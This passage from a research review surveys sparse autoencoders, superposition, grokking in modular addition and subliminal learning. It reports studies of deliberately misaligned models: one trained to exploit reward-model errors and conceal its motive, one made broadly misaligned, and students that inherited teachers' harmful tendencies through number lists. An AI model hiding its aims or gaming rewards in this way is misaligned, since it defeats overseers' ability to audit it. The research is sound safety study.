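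The toy network gave researchers a reason to expect the method to work. If networks store more features than they have dimensions, a dictionary should have more directions than the layer has units, and if this is possible only because features are rare, the latents should be sparse. The toy network also gave researchers data whose true features were known. Later in 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained a sparse autoencoder on toy data and had some success in recovering the true features. Cunningham and colleagues say they built on that work. Bricken and colleagues first tried several classic methods of dictionary learning, then switched to an autoencoder similar to Sharkey's because it could handle billions of examples and because they worried that a more powerful algorithm might find features in the activations that the language model itself couldn't access. They also used toy models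 to test design details.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, present this history as a model for the field, in which researchers formed a hypothesis about features, tested it in a toy setting, and then built a practical tool. This account is accurate, and the researchers' papers document each step, but saying that the toy network produced the tool would overstate its role. Yun and colleagues had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer, and others would probably have followed. The toy network mattered because its results convinced a well-funded group that the method was worth scaling up.

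### Uses in safety work

The best-documented safety test is an exercise that Anthropic ran with its own researchers, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One team made up 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. The team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them and not to admit why. The model also exploited the other five, which showed that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models. Four other teams then had to work out what was wrong with it.

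The three teams that succeeded all had access to the training data, and the key step was finding the few documents that described the errors. The fastest team found them with a sparse autoencoder in 90 minutes of one researcher's work. The team gave the model a prompt about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked through the active features until it found one that responded to texts about reward model errors. Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data, using the same prompt, worked equally well.

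The autoencoder had a clearer advantage in explaining why the model put chocolate in an omelette. A search for similar training documents turned up only recipes, but the features active while the model wrote its recipe included some about reward model errors. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic concluded that the work does not yet show whether interpretability improves audits in practice. The model was also unusual because a small set of documents explained everything wrong with it.

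At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned much more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one good and one bad, to the same prompts. For each direction d in the autoencoder's dictionary, they estimated how much the direction contributed to an answer:

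−(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to a. The estimate is large when a direction is unusually active and makes the answer more likely. The researchers picked the 100 directions whose estimates differed most between bad and good answers and tested each by steering, that is, adding the direction to a model's activations or suppressing it.

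One direction is associated with words like "outrage" and "unacceptable" and with heated political writing. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53%, more than any other direction tested. The same direction ranked first in a repeat of the analysis on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. It increased that behavior by 40%, which suggests a link between the two faults that would have been hard to guess.

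The formula uses only the autoencoder's list of directions, typically about two million, and ignores its encoder. That list let the researchers search for a cause without first guessing what it was. But they compared the chosen directions only with others from the same autoencoder, so they didn't test whether a simpler method would have found an equally good direction.

Anthropic also uses autoencoders to examine its own models. *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that the company's researchers usually start from a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the important features that were active. These features may indicate, for example, distress or suspicion of being tested. The researchers can then monitor other conversations for the same features or trace how they led to the model's answer. They isolated the relevant groups of features for the system card of Claude Opus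 4.6, the safety report published with that model in 2026, by comparing the model's features on contrasting prompts.

They needed such a comparison because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Anthropic has experimented with averaging the model's activations over a whole message before training the autoencoder. Another model judged that the resulting features described a message more completely than features made without averaging 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out the right message from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95%.

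Unlike most of the theory discussed so far, sparse autoencoders have demonstrated uses in safety work. In each of these uses, the autoencoder helped researchers form a hypothesis, which they then had to test in some other way. None of the three documents describes a model release decision that depended on an autoencoder's results.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A safety team that already knows what it is looking for can use a linear probe instead of a sparse autoencoder. A probe is a single direction fitted to labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested both methods on 113 classification datasets. They included cases with few examples, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data, where they expected autoencoders to help. Autoencoder latents sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary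 methods brought no consistent improvement.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests. Probes on the raw activations did better than probes on autoencoder latents, especially on kinds of requests that weren't in the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

The usual scores may also be too easy to achieve. Shi and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which Korznikov and colleagues kept autoencoders' directions close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, so a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

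The dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. The runs shared only about 30% of their features. If a network had one true list of features and the method found it, the overlap should be much higher. A team auditing a model might therefore miss a suspicious feature in one dictionary that it would have found in another.

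A probe can detect only what somebody has thought of and labeled, which weakens the objection about probes. Neither the OpenAI researchers nor the auditing teams knew in advance what they were looking for. Anthropic's routine combines the two methods by using a feature found by the autoencoder as a probe. The other two objections are harder to answer, because what an autoencoder finds seems to depend partly on the autoencoder itself.

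### Features that are not single directions

Part of the explanation may be that some features don't fit the linear representation hypothesis in its simplest form. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that the language model Mistral-7B represents the months of the year as points on a ring, in calendar order. Moving the activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. A ring needs at least two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it.

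They proved that an autoencoder handles such a feature badly. Suppose it must reconstruct points on a circle using only one latent at a time, with an error of at most 10% of the radius. Each direction covers an angle of about 11.5 degrees, so the autoencoder needs 16 directions even if each one also covers the opposite side. For an error of 1% it needs nearly 160. The number grows faster for features with more dimensions.

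Allowing two latents at a time removes the geometric problem, since two perpendicular directions can reach every point on the circle. But the penalty on the latents still encourages splitting. To reach a point halfway between two perpendicular directions on a circle of radius 1, the autoencoder has to use 0.71 of each, for a total of 1.41, while a third direction pointing straight at it would need a total of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that adding such directions can lower the training loss even when two are enough for a perfect reconstruction. In Mistral-7B, the ordinary autoencoder spread the months over many latents. Among the latents that responded to names of months, the 12 most involved accounted for only 28% of the activity.

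The proposed remedy replaces single directions with small groups that switch on together. Two groups then accounted for 67% of the corresponding activity, and one of them contained the whole ring. In tests on GPT-2, the new autoencoders predicted the members of a category, such as particular months, more accurately from a few numbers, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Other latents may not correspond to a concept. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated from the weights which tokens each latent makes more likely, and tested whether those tokens form a coherent group, such as "cold", "ice" and "frozen". In two Gemma-2 models, 24% and 26% of the latents passed. The exact share means little, because Liu and Deng chose the cutoffs by inspecting samples. The latents that passed do seem to have the expected effect. Deleting one changed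 the score of its main token more than deleting a similar latent that had failed in 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer. Some of the other latents may help direct attention to the right place in the text, a role that a verbal description would miss.

### What holds in larger networks

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition itself and the mixture of clean and polysemantic units would probably generalize, but they were much less sure about the geometry.

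The evidence for superposition in language models is good but indirect. Researchers have repeatedly found more interpretable directions than a layer has dimensions, and steering with many of them has predictable effects. The toy network also reproduces a pattern seen in language models, where a unit's strongest responses have one clear meaning and its weaker ones are a mixture, but this is a retrodiction because people had already noticed the pattern. The superposition account of scaling laws has some support too. The fitted exponent for width in language models is 0.91, close to the 1 predicted by the simplest argument, but this doesn't identify the mechanism.

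The geometry depends on details of the setup. According to Shi and colleagues, changing the loss can replace the small polygons with one large block of overlapping features. If features tend to occur together, the network may instead arrange them in clusters and rings. These arrangements look more like the ones researchers have found in language models, such as the ring of months, so toy networks with correlated features may be the better guide to those models.

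The prediction that training a network to resist attacks reduces superposition has held only in some cases. Overlapping directions should help an attacker, who can make small changes to many unrelated features so that their combined interference causes a false reading. Training against attacks did reduce superposition in the toy network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction on image classifiers. Superposition fell when the task was hard or the network small, but when the task was easy and the network had capacity to spare, superposition increased even as the network became more robust. The researchers had to measure superposition with sparse autoencoders, so doubts about that method also apply to these results. In toy networks, where the correct answer is known, their measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

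It is also unclear how much networks compute with features in superposition, as opposed to storing them. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 units to calculate the absolute values of 100 features, and the units shared the work when the features were rare. Later experiments, which Shi and colleagues review, show that such results can be fragile. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained 50 units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had units. Bhagat and colleagues then found that this advantage came from an unintended mixing of the features in the training target and disappeared without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks on the corrected task with two losses, neither of which is used to train language models. A network trained on squared error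 dropped half of the features, but when they penalized the fourth power of the error instead, the network spread each feature over five to seven units.

Theorists have made more progress on how many features a layer could hold. Suppose that at most k features are active at once and that a network reads each with a single linear step. Garg and colleagues proved in 2026 that if this has to work for every possible combination of k features, the width must grow nearly as the square of k. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, showed that much less is enough if it only has to work with high probability. For M possible features with values between −1 and 1, an error of at most ε and a failure probability of δ, a sufficient width (ignoring noise) is

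(2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ)

With a million possible features, 50 active at once, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, this comes to about 7,600 dimensions, so layers several thousand units wide could plausibly hold a million features. Doubling the number of active features only doubles the required width. But the guarantee still allows the network to misread rare combinations of features, and an attacker could look for those.

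Vompa's proof assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to the features' values. In the toy network, training instead arranges the directions to suit the features. Nobody has shown which description better fits large language models.

Theorists also disagree about how a network decodes its features. A standard autoencoder decodes them in one step. Bricken and colleagues counted this as an advantage because a single layer of a language model is about as powerful as the autoencoder. Vompa points out that a transformer has many layers and could decode features over several steps. If it does, it might pack them too densely for a standard autoencoder to detect. Vompa's alternative refines its estimate over repeated steps and recovers features that a single step misses, but it may also recover features that the language model never uses.

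For safety, the most important assumption is that an autoencoder finds the directions the network actually uses. Shi and colleagues distinguish this from reconstructing the activations accurately, because different dictionaries can reconstruct them equally well. They cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues, who solved a simplified autoencoder exactly and found that it recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. In a toy network, researchers can compare the recovered directions with the real ones. Elhage and colleagues hoped eventually to list every feature of a model so that a safety team could show that certain harmful mechanisms are absent, but a dictionary that changes with the random seed is not reliable enough for that.

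## A small network that learns modular addition

Researchers have come close to a complete account of one small transformer, which adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Nobody can yet list even all the features of a language model. For the small transformer, researchers know what most of the parts compute and how those parts developed during training, and they have derived much of this mathematically for similar networks. By the toy-network standard, this work has a stronger claim to count as theory than the work on superposition, but it has done much less for safety because it has not led to a tool like the sparse autoencoder.

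### Grokking

Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12, the modulus, leaves a remainder of 1. Researchers train a network on part of the addition table and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to learn even the order of the numbers from the table.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of several mathematical operations. In one run, on division modulo 97, the network was trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed almost no sign of generalizing until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to reach the same accuracy. They called this delayed generalization grokking.

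The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When a network was trained on 25% to 30% of the table to combine permutations, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose together.

### Adding with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Lawrence Chan (the critic of learning mechanics) and colleagues worked out how such a network gets its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It soon fitted the training examples, and after around 10,000 steps it learned to answer the others too.

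The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is a whole number that determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

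This adds the angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the network gets the remainder without dividing. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. These are the scores when the network adds up one, two or three frequencies:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
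|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to find the correct answer, but more frequencies widen the gap between its score and the scores of wrong answers, because a wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is further away on another. With a modulus of 113 and a single frequency, the best wrong answers would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

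To test this explanation, they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the test loss fell by about 80%. The idealized algorithm works better than the network, which suggests that most of what the explanation leaves out is noise. When they deleted the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing. The explanation has some gaps, since 79 of the 512 hidden units didn't closely follow a single frequency.

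### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to study how the network had trained. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden jump in performance. Barak and colleagues had introduced the idea in 2022. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output. The excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, which shows how much the network depends on them.

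For the first 1,400 steps, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorizing examples without using the key frequencies. From then until step 9,400, the training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually switched to the trigonometric algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the network still failed on new examples because noise from the memorized answers interfered with the algorithm. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorized answers and the test loss dropped suddenly.

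Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay favors the algorithm because memorizing more examples takes more weight, while the algorithm takes the same amount for any number of examples. Their networks never grokked without some form of regularization.

### Other algorithms for the same task

A small change to the network can lead to a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) held a transformer's attention constant, which removed its means of multiplying sines and cosines. The network averaged the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles as in the "Clock" algorithm above. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, so the network can find the sum by identifying that line, or "pizza slice".

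This "Pizza" algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. The network makes up for this by using several circles. In one network with a modulus of 59, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Each unit responds to a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and only the correct answer belongs to all the groups. They proved that the number of frequencies this requires grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula implies that, for a modulus of 113, four random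 frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of a tenth of its score, and that six are enough for a modulus of 1,130. In networks trained with moduli of many sizes, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

Whether the two algorithms count as the same therefore depends on the level of description, and researchers can choose the wrong description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this happened with modular multiplication. Networks trained on it use only a few frequencies when the analysis writes each number as a power of a suitable base and works with the exponents, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier analyses didn't use these exponents and found every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm.

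Extending the analysis from modular addition to permutations led experts to disagree about what even very small networks do. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that networks combine permutations using a generalized version of the trigonometric algorithm. McCracken and colleagues recount that Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

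### Why training finds this solution

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that in an idealized network, making the correct answer's lead over the others as large as possible is enough to produce trigonometric features. But the proof requires an unusual form of regularization, and the solution with the largest lead uses every frequency, while transformers typically learn only a few.

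He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived how the features emerge in a two-layer network. Each hidden unit starts with random weights that contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that starts out strongest and whose input and output waves are best aligned grows exponentially faster than the rest, until it is the only one left in the unit. Their main proofs are for units that square their input, though most of their experiments use the ordinary ReLU.

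These are retrodictions, since Nanda and colleagues had already found the features. But they give a mathematical account of why training produces the toy network's mechanism, which most interpretability results lack. Simon and colleagues count such work among the solvable cases that support learning mechanics.

### Addition in language models

Extending this work to large networks has gone better than one might expect. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. This was ordinary rather than modular addition, and nobody had trained the models specifically for it. The paper found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 27 and 45, a model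 could move 5 places from 7 on the circle that repeats every 10 to get the last digit, 2, and use the circle that repeats every 100 to get the full answer, 72.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J, one of the three, a problem with the wrong first number and replaced its internal activations for that number with a helix fitted to the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Substituting the real activations raised it by 8.34, and substituting a standard statistical summary of the same size as the helix raised it by 6.13. The researchers also traced the calculation through the model and found that some attention heads bring the two helices together, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

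However, they could not isolate the step where the model combines the angles, so they don't know whether it uses the trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in individual units. There is therefore strong evidence for circles but weaker evidence for the complete Clock algorithm.

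### Is grokking worth explaining?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that explaining grokking has little value in itself because it rarely happens in practice. Researchers have mostly seen it on small artificial datasets. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on handwritten digits, but only by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and making the initial weights unusually large. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes transformers that trained on arithmetic for a long time and reached about 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of problem, but stayed at 0% on a held-out kind. Researchers usually identify grokking by comparing training and test accuracy. That comparison doesn't work for language models, which developers train to predict text but judge on other tasks, so *Grokking in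 LLM Pretraining?* (2025) had to adapt the definition of grokking before looking for it there.

Jeffares and van der Schaar distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which fit one phenomenon and imply nothing about others, from broad explanatory theories, which concern general principles and can be wrong about other cases. To parody the first kind, they rounded a network's parameters and counted the primes among them. The count tracked test performance during grokking but had no practical use. They also point out that a list of every weight, activation and gradient would explain any network perfectly and teach us almost nothing. This is a problem for the toy-network standard, because it implies that even a complete understanding of a small network is valuable only if some of it applies elsewhere.

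The explanation of grokking in modular addition has a narrow part and a broad one. The trigonometry is narrow. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, which has no circuits of this kind. The broad part is that regularization slowly moves a model from a solution that memorizes to one that generalizes. Liu and colleagues turned a version of this into a prediction. If weight decay of strength γ shrinks the weights from size w₀ to the size w₁ at which the network generalizes, the delay should be about

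ln(w₀/w₁) / γ

so halving the weight decay should double it. This held in a toy network trained to imitate another.

The size of the weights can't be the whole explanation, though. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, took a network that had already grokked, deleted 60% of its weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained it again. The delay largely disappeared, but it persisted in full networks with equally small weights and in networks that other methods had made equally sparse. The delay therefore depended on which connections were kept. Grokking has thus helped to test a broad theory, which is how Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend using it.

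To the objection that curiosity is reason enough, Jeffares and van der Schaar also reply that most deep learning researchers want their work to be useful eventually. To the objection that nobody can tell in advance which explanations will be useful, they reply that a rough estimate is still better than chance. That is reasonable, but the work on modular addition shows how rough such estimates can be, since later researchers took from it the algorithm they looked for in GPT-J. Even if grokking never occurs in practice, interpretability researchers can use the task to check their methods on a network whose mechanism they largely know. Jeffares and van der Schaar list better progress measures among the benefits of grokking research, so their criticism applies mainly to work that stops at explaining the delay.

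### Early warning of new capabilities

Progress measures appeal to safety researchers because they might reveal a dangerous capability before it appears. Nanda and colleagues cite a finding that a model made as little as 30% larger can start exploiting flaws in its reward. If such changes build up gradually inside the network, a developer could watch for them during training.

But the researchers could not have used these two measures as a warning, because both depend on the five key frequencies, which they knew only from the finished network. A third measure, how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, doesn't require knowing which ones, but it rose sharply only in the last phase, when the test loss was already dropping. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come.

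A developer might instead study a finished model and watch for the same mechanism when training the next one. This would be difficult even for modular addition. Three of Nanda and colleagues' runs differed only in their random seed, yet no key frequency appeared in all three. Changing the architecture can also make the network learn Pizza instead of Clock. The developer would need a description general enough to cover all these cases, like the one McCracken and colleagues proposed two years later.

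Nanda and colleagues suggested two other routes: using small models to recognize fragments of a mechanism in large ones, and finding measures that work for any task. Researchers who track the learning coefficient during training are attempting the second. None of this work describes a developer using a progress measure to anticipate a dangerous capability, so the case has given safety researchers an idea to pursue but is not yet a safety advance.

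## Subliminal learning in a theorem, a toy network and language models

Research on subliminal learning began with a safety problem in commercial language models, unlike the work on modular addition. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's preferences, and even its misalignment, by training on lists of numbers that the other model wrote. Their paper also contained a theorem and an experiment on a small digit classifier, so one can ask how much each added to the warning.

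### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Developers often train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, a practice called distillation. Cloud and colleagues used two copies of the same base model as teacher and student. They told the teacher in its system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers. Finally, they trained the student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and asked it for its favorite animal.

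With GPT-4.1, students named the owl in over 60% of answers, up from 12% before training, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026). The researchers also trained students on numbers from misaligned teachers, after removing numbers with bad associations such as 666 and 911. These students still inherited harmful tendencies, and some of their answers openly called for violence or crime.

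The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found it for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer when teacher and student had different base models. This suggests the lists don't contain a coded message about owls, since another model should have been able to learn from such a message too.

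Later researchers reproduced the effect but found it fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students that named wolves in 50% of answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. They saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, although *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer in an 8-billion-parameter version of that model.

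### One small step from a shared start

The theorem assumes that teacher and student start with the same parameters, θ₀, and that each takes one sufficiently small step of gradient descent. The teacher's step lowers some loss L, which could be a loss that falls as the model states a stronger preference for owls. The student's step brings its outputs closer to the teacher's, on any choice of inputs. Under these assumptions, the angle between the two steps is at most 90 degrees. Unless it is exactly 90 degrees, the student's step also lowers L, although the student never trained on L.

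Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument, which takes only a few lines if the student minimizes squared error:

1. The teacher's step is Δθ_T = −ε∇L(θ₀), where ε is its learning rate.
2. This changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔθ_T, where J lists the slope of each output with respect to each parameter at θ₀.
3. The student is still at θ₀, so JΔθ_T is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. A gradient step to close the gap is Δθ_S = ηJᵀJΔθ_T, where η is the student's learning rate.
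4. The product of the two steps is Δθ_T · Δθ_S = η‖JΔθ_T‖², which can't be negative.
5. Since Δθ_T points down the slope of L, the student's step changes L by about −(η/ε)‖JΔθ_T‖², so L falls or stays the same.

The shared start matters in the third step because it gives both models the same J. Suppose a network has one trainable weight, a, which starts at 1. Its task output is a, and its unrelated output is pa, with p fixed at 1. Training raises the teacher's a to 1.1, so its unrelated output also rises to 1.1. A student with the same p has to raise a to match that output, so its task output rises too. A student with p = −1 starts with an unrelated output of −1, so it has to lower a to get closer to 1.1, and its task output falls.

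The theorem doesn't establish how large the effect is. If the teacher's step leaves the chosen outputs unchanged, JΔθ_T is zero and the student learns nothing. Real training also takes many steps, and J changes during training. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a teacher modified only by a system prompt, because its weights never changed. Cloud and colleagues also got transfer from fine-tuned teachers, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes, and those teachers are closer to the theorem's assumptions.

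Cloud and colleagues presented the theorem to help explain their findings, not as a prediction that the experiments then confirmed. It accounts after the fact for the most puzzling finding, that teacher and student need the same base model. But "we don't know exactly how it works," Cloud said in IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*.

### A digit classifier that never sees a digit

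The theorem doesn't depend on language, so the effect should also be possible in much simpler networks. Cloud and colleagues tested this on a classifier for MNIST handwritten digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats a version of this test in which the network has two hidden layers of 256 units, ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten outputs. Its extra outputs change too, but only because they depend on the same hidden layers.

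The student starts from the same random weights and learns to reproduce the three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. It is never trained on digits, labels or the teacher's digit outputs. Over 100 runs, students classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly, ranging from 26% to 76%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Kitkana and Arora then tested whether the student's later steps also help, which the theorem leaves open. They compared the gradient for imitating the teacher with the gradient for classifying digits. The two pointed in compatible directions in 78% of the steps but were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the shared component from every step, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10%, but it imitated the extra outputs as well as before. A tiny alignment sustained over about 300 steps therefore explains the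 transfer in this network.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives more details of the toy experiment. In a one-step approximation, the change in the student's digit outputs is a matrix of the form MMᵀ times the direction that lowers the digit loss. A matrix of that form can't reverse a direction, which is also the theorem's result. M depends on the number of extra outputs and on the images, which explains why more extra outputs help and why random noise works better than real images, though people had already observed both effects. The paper extends the analysis to teachers that take many steps, but still assumes that the student stays close to the teacher in parameter space, as lazy networks stay close to their starting parameters.

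Zhang and Chen found that this approximation fails when a high learning rate moves the teacher too far from the shared start. As they raised the rate, the student's accuracy first rose with the teacher's and then fell. In a more ordinary kind of distillation, they trained networks on images of digits and clothing, then taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained the student on digit images alone, to match only the teacher's digit outputs. A network with four hidden units picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, wider ones picked up less, and small convolutional networks picked up essentially none.

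All of these outcomes are compatible with the theorem, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a particular dataset is dangerous. The theorem does make it unlikely that the effect is specific to OpenAI's models or to language. The toy experiment also shows that the effect can be large and last through hundreds of steps. But neither was needed to show that filtering fails in language models, because Cloud and colleagues had measured that directly.

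### How a preference gets into the numbers

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism in language models. In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed that tokens are entangled, so making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer persists without those numbers. They traced it to a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Ignoring these positions in training mostly removes the effect, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts.

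Blank and colleagues explained how the student turns such differences into a preference. They calculated a steering vector, the average change that a prompt about loving cats makes to a model's activations. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, almost nothing transferred. Without this removal, the student learned a similar vector, and undoing that change removed over half of its new preference.

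The steering vector also predicts which preferences will transfer. When Blank and colleagues added the vectors for 16 animals to the original model, the effects on its preferences correlated at 0.75 with those in students trained on numbers. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on its preferences, and none of these four preferences transferred to students. The theorem can't predict which preferences will transfer. But adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations is much like changing a set of biases, so on this account teachers with only a system prompt may come closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions.

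Researchers disagreed for several months about which kinds of training allow transfer. Most had used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can have. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called transfer an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found that transfer required an adaptive optimizer such as Adam.

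In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed that neither is necessary. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but with the best rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also produced a strong preference. Plain gradient descent produced transfer with 100,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated 30 times.

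Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change to a model. On their account, anything that favors simple solutions, including a low rank or more data, makes the student more likely to learn the preference than to memorize the lists.

These results weaken the theorem as an explanation. It describes plain gradient descent on a network's parameters, but language models were slowest to acquire the trait under plain gradient descent and when all the weights were trained. The results don't contradict the theorem, which allows the effect to be tiny, but they do mean that something else, perhaps the preference for simple solutions, determines whether the effect is large enough to notice.

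### Transfer between different models

The theorem shows that a shared start is sufficient for the student to move toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. It doesn't show that a shared start is necessary, though the early experiments suggested it was. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), for instance, argues that it is necessary because a teacher maps its preferences to numbers almost as a random network would, and only a student with the same weights can recover the preferences from those numbers.

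Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small language models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They discovered that some published Pythia models that should have had different starting weights did not, so they trained their own. The table shows how many students named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student, which had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers, and the median gain among those students:

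| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
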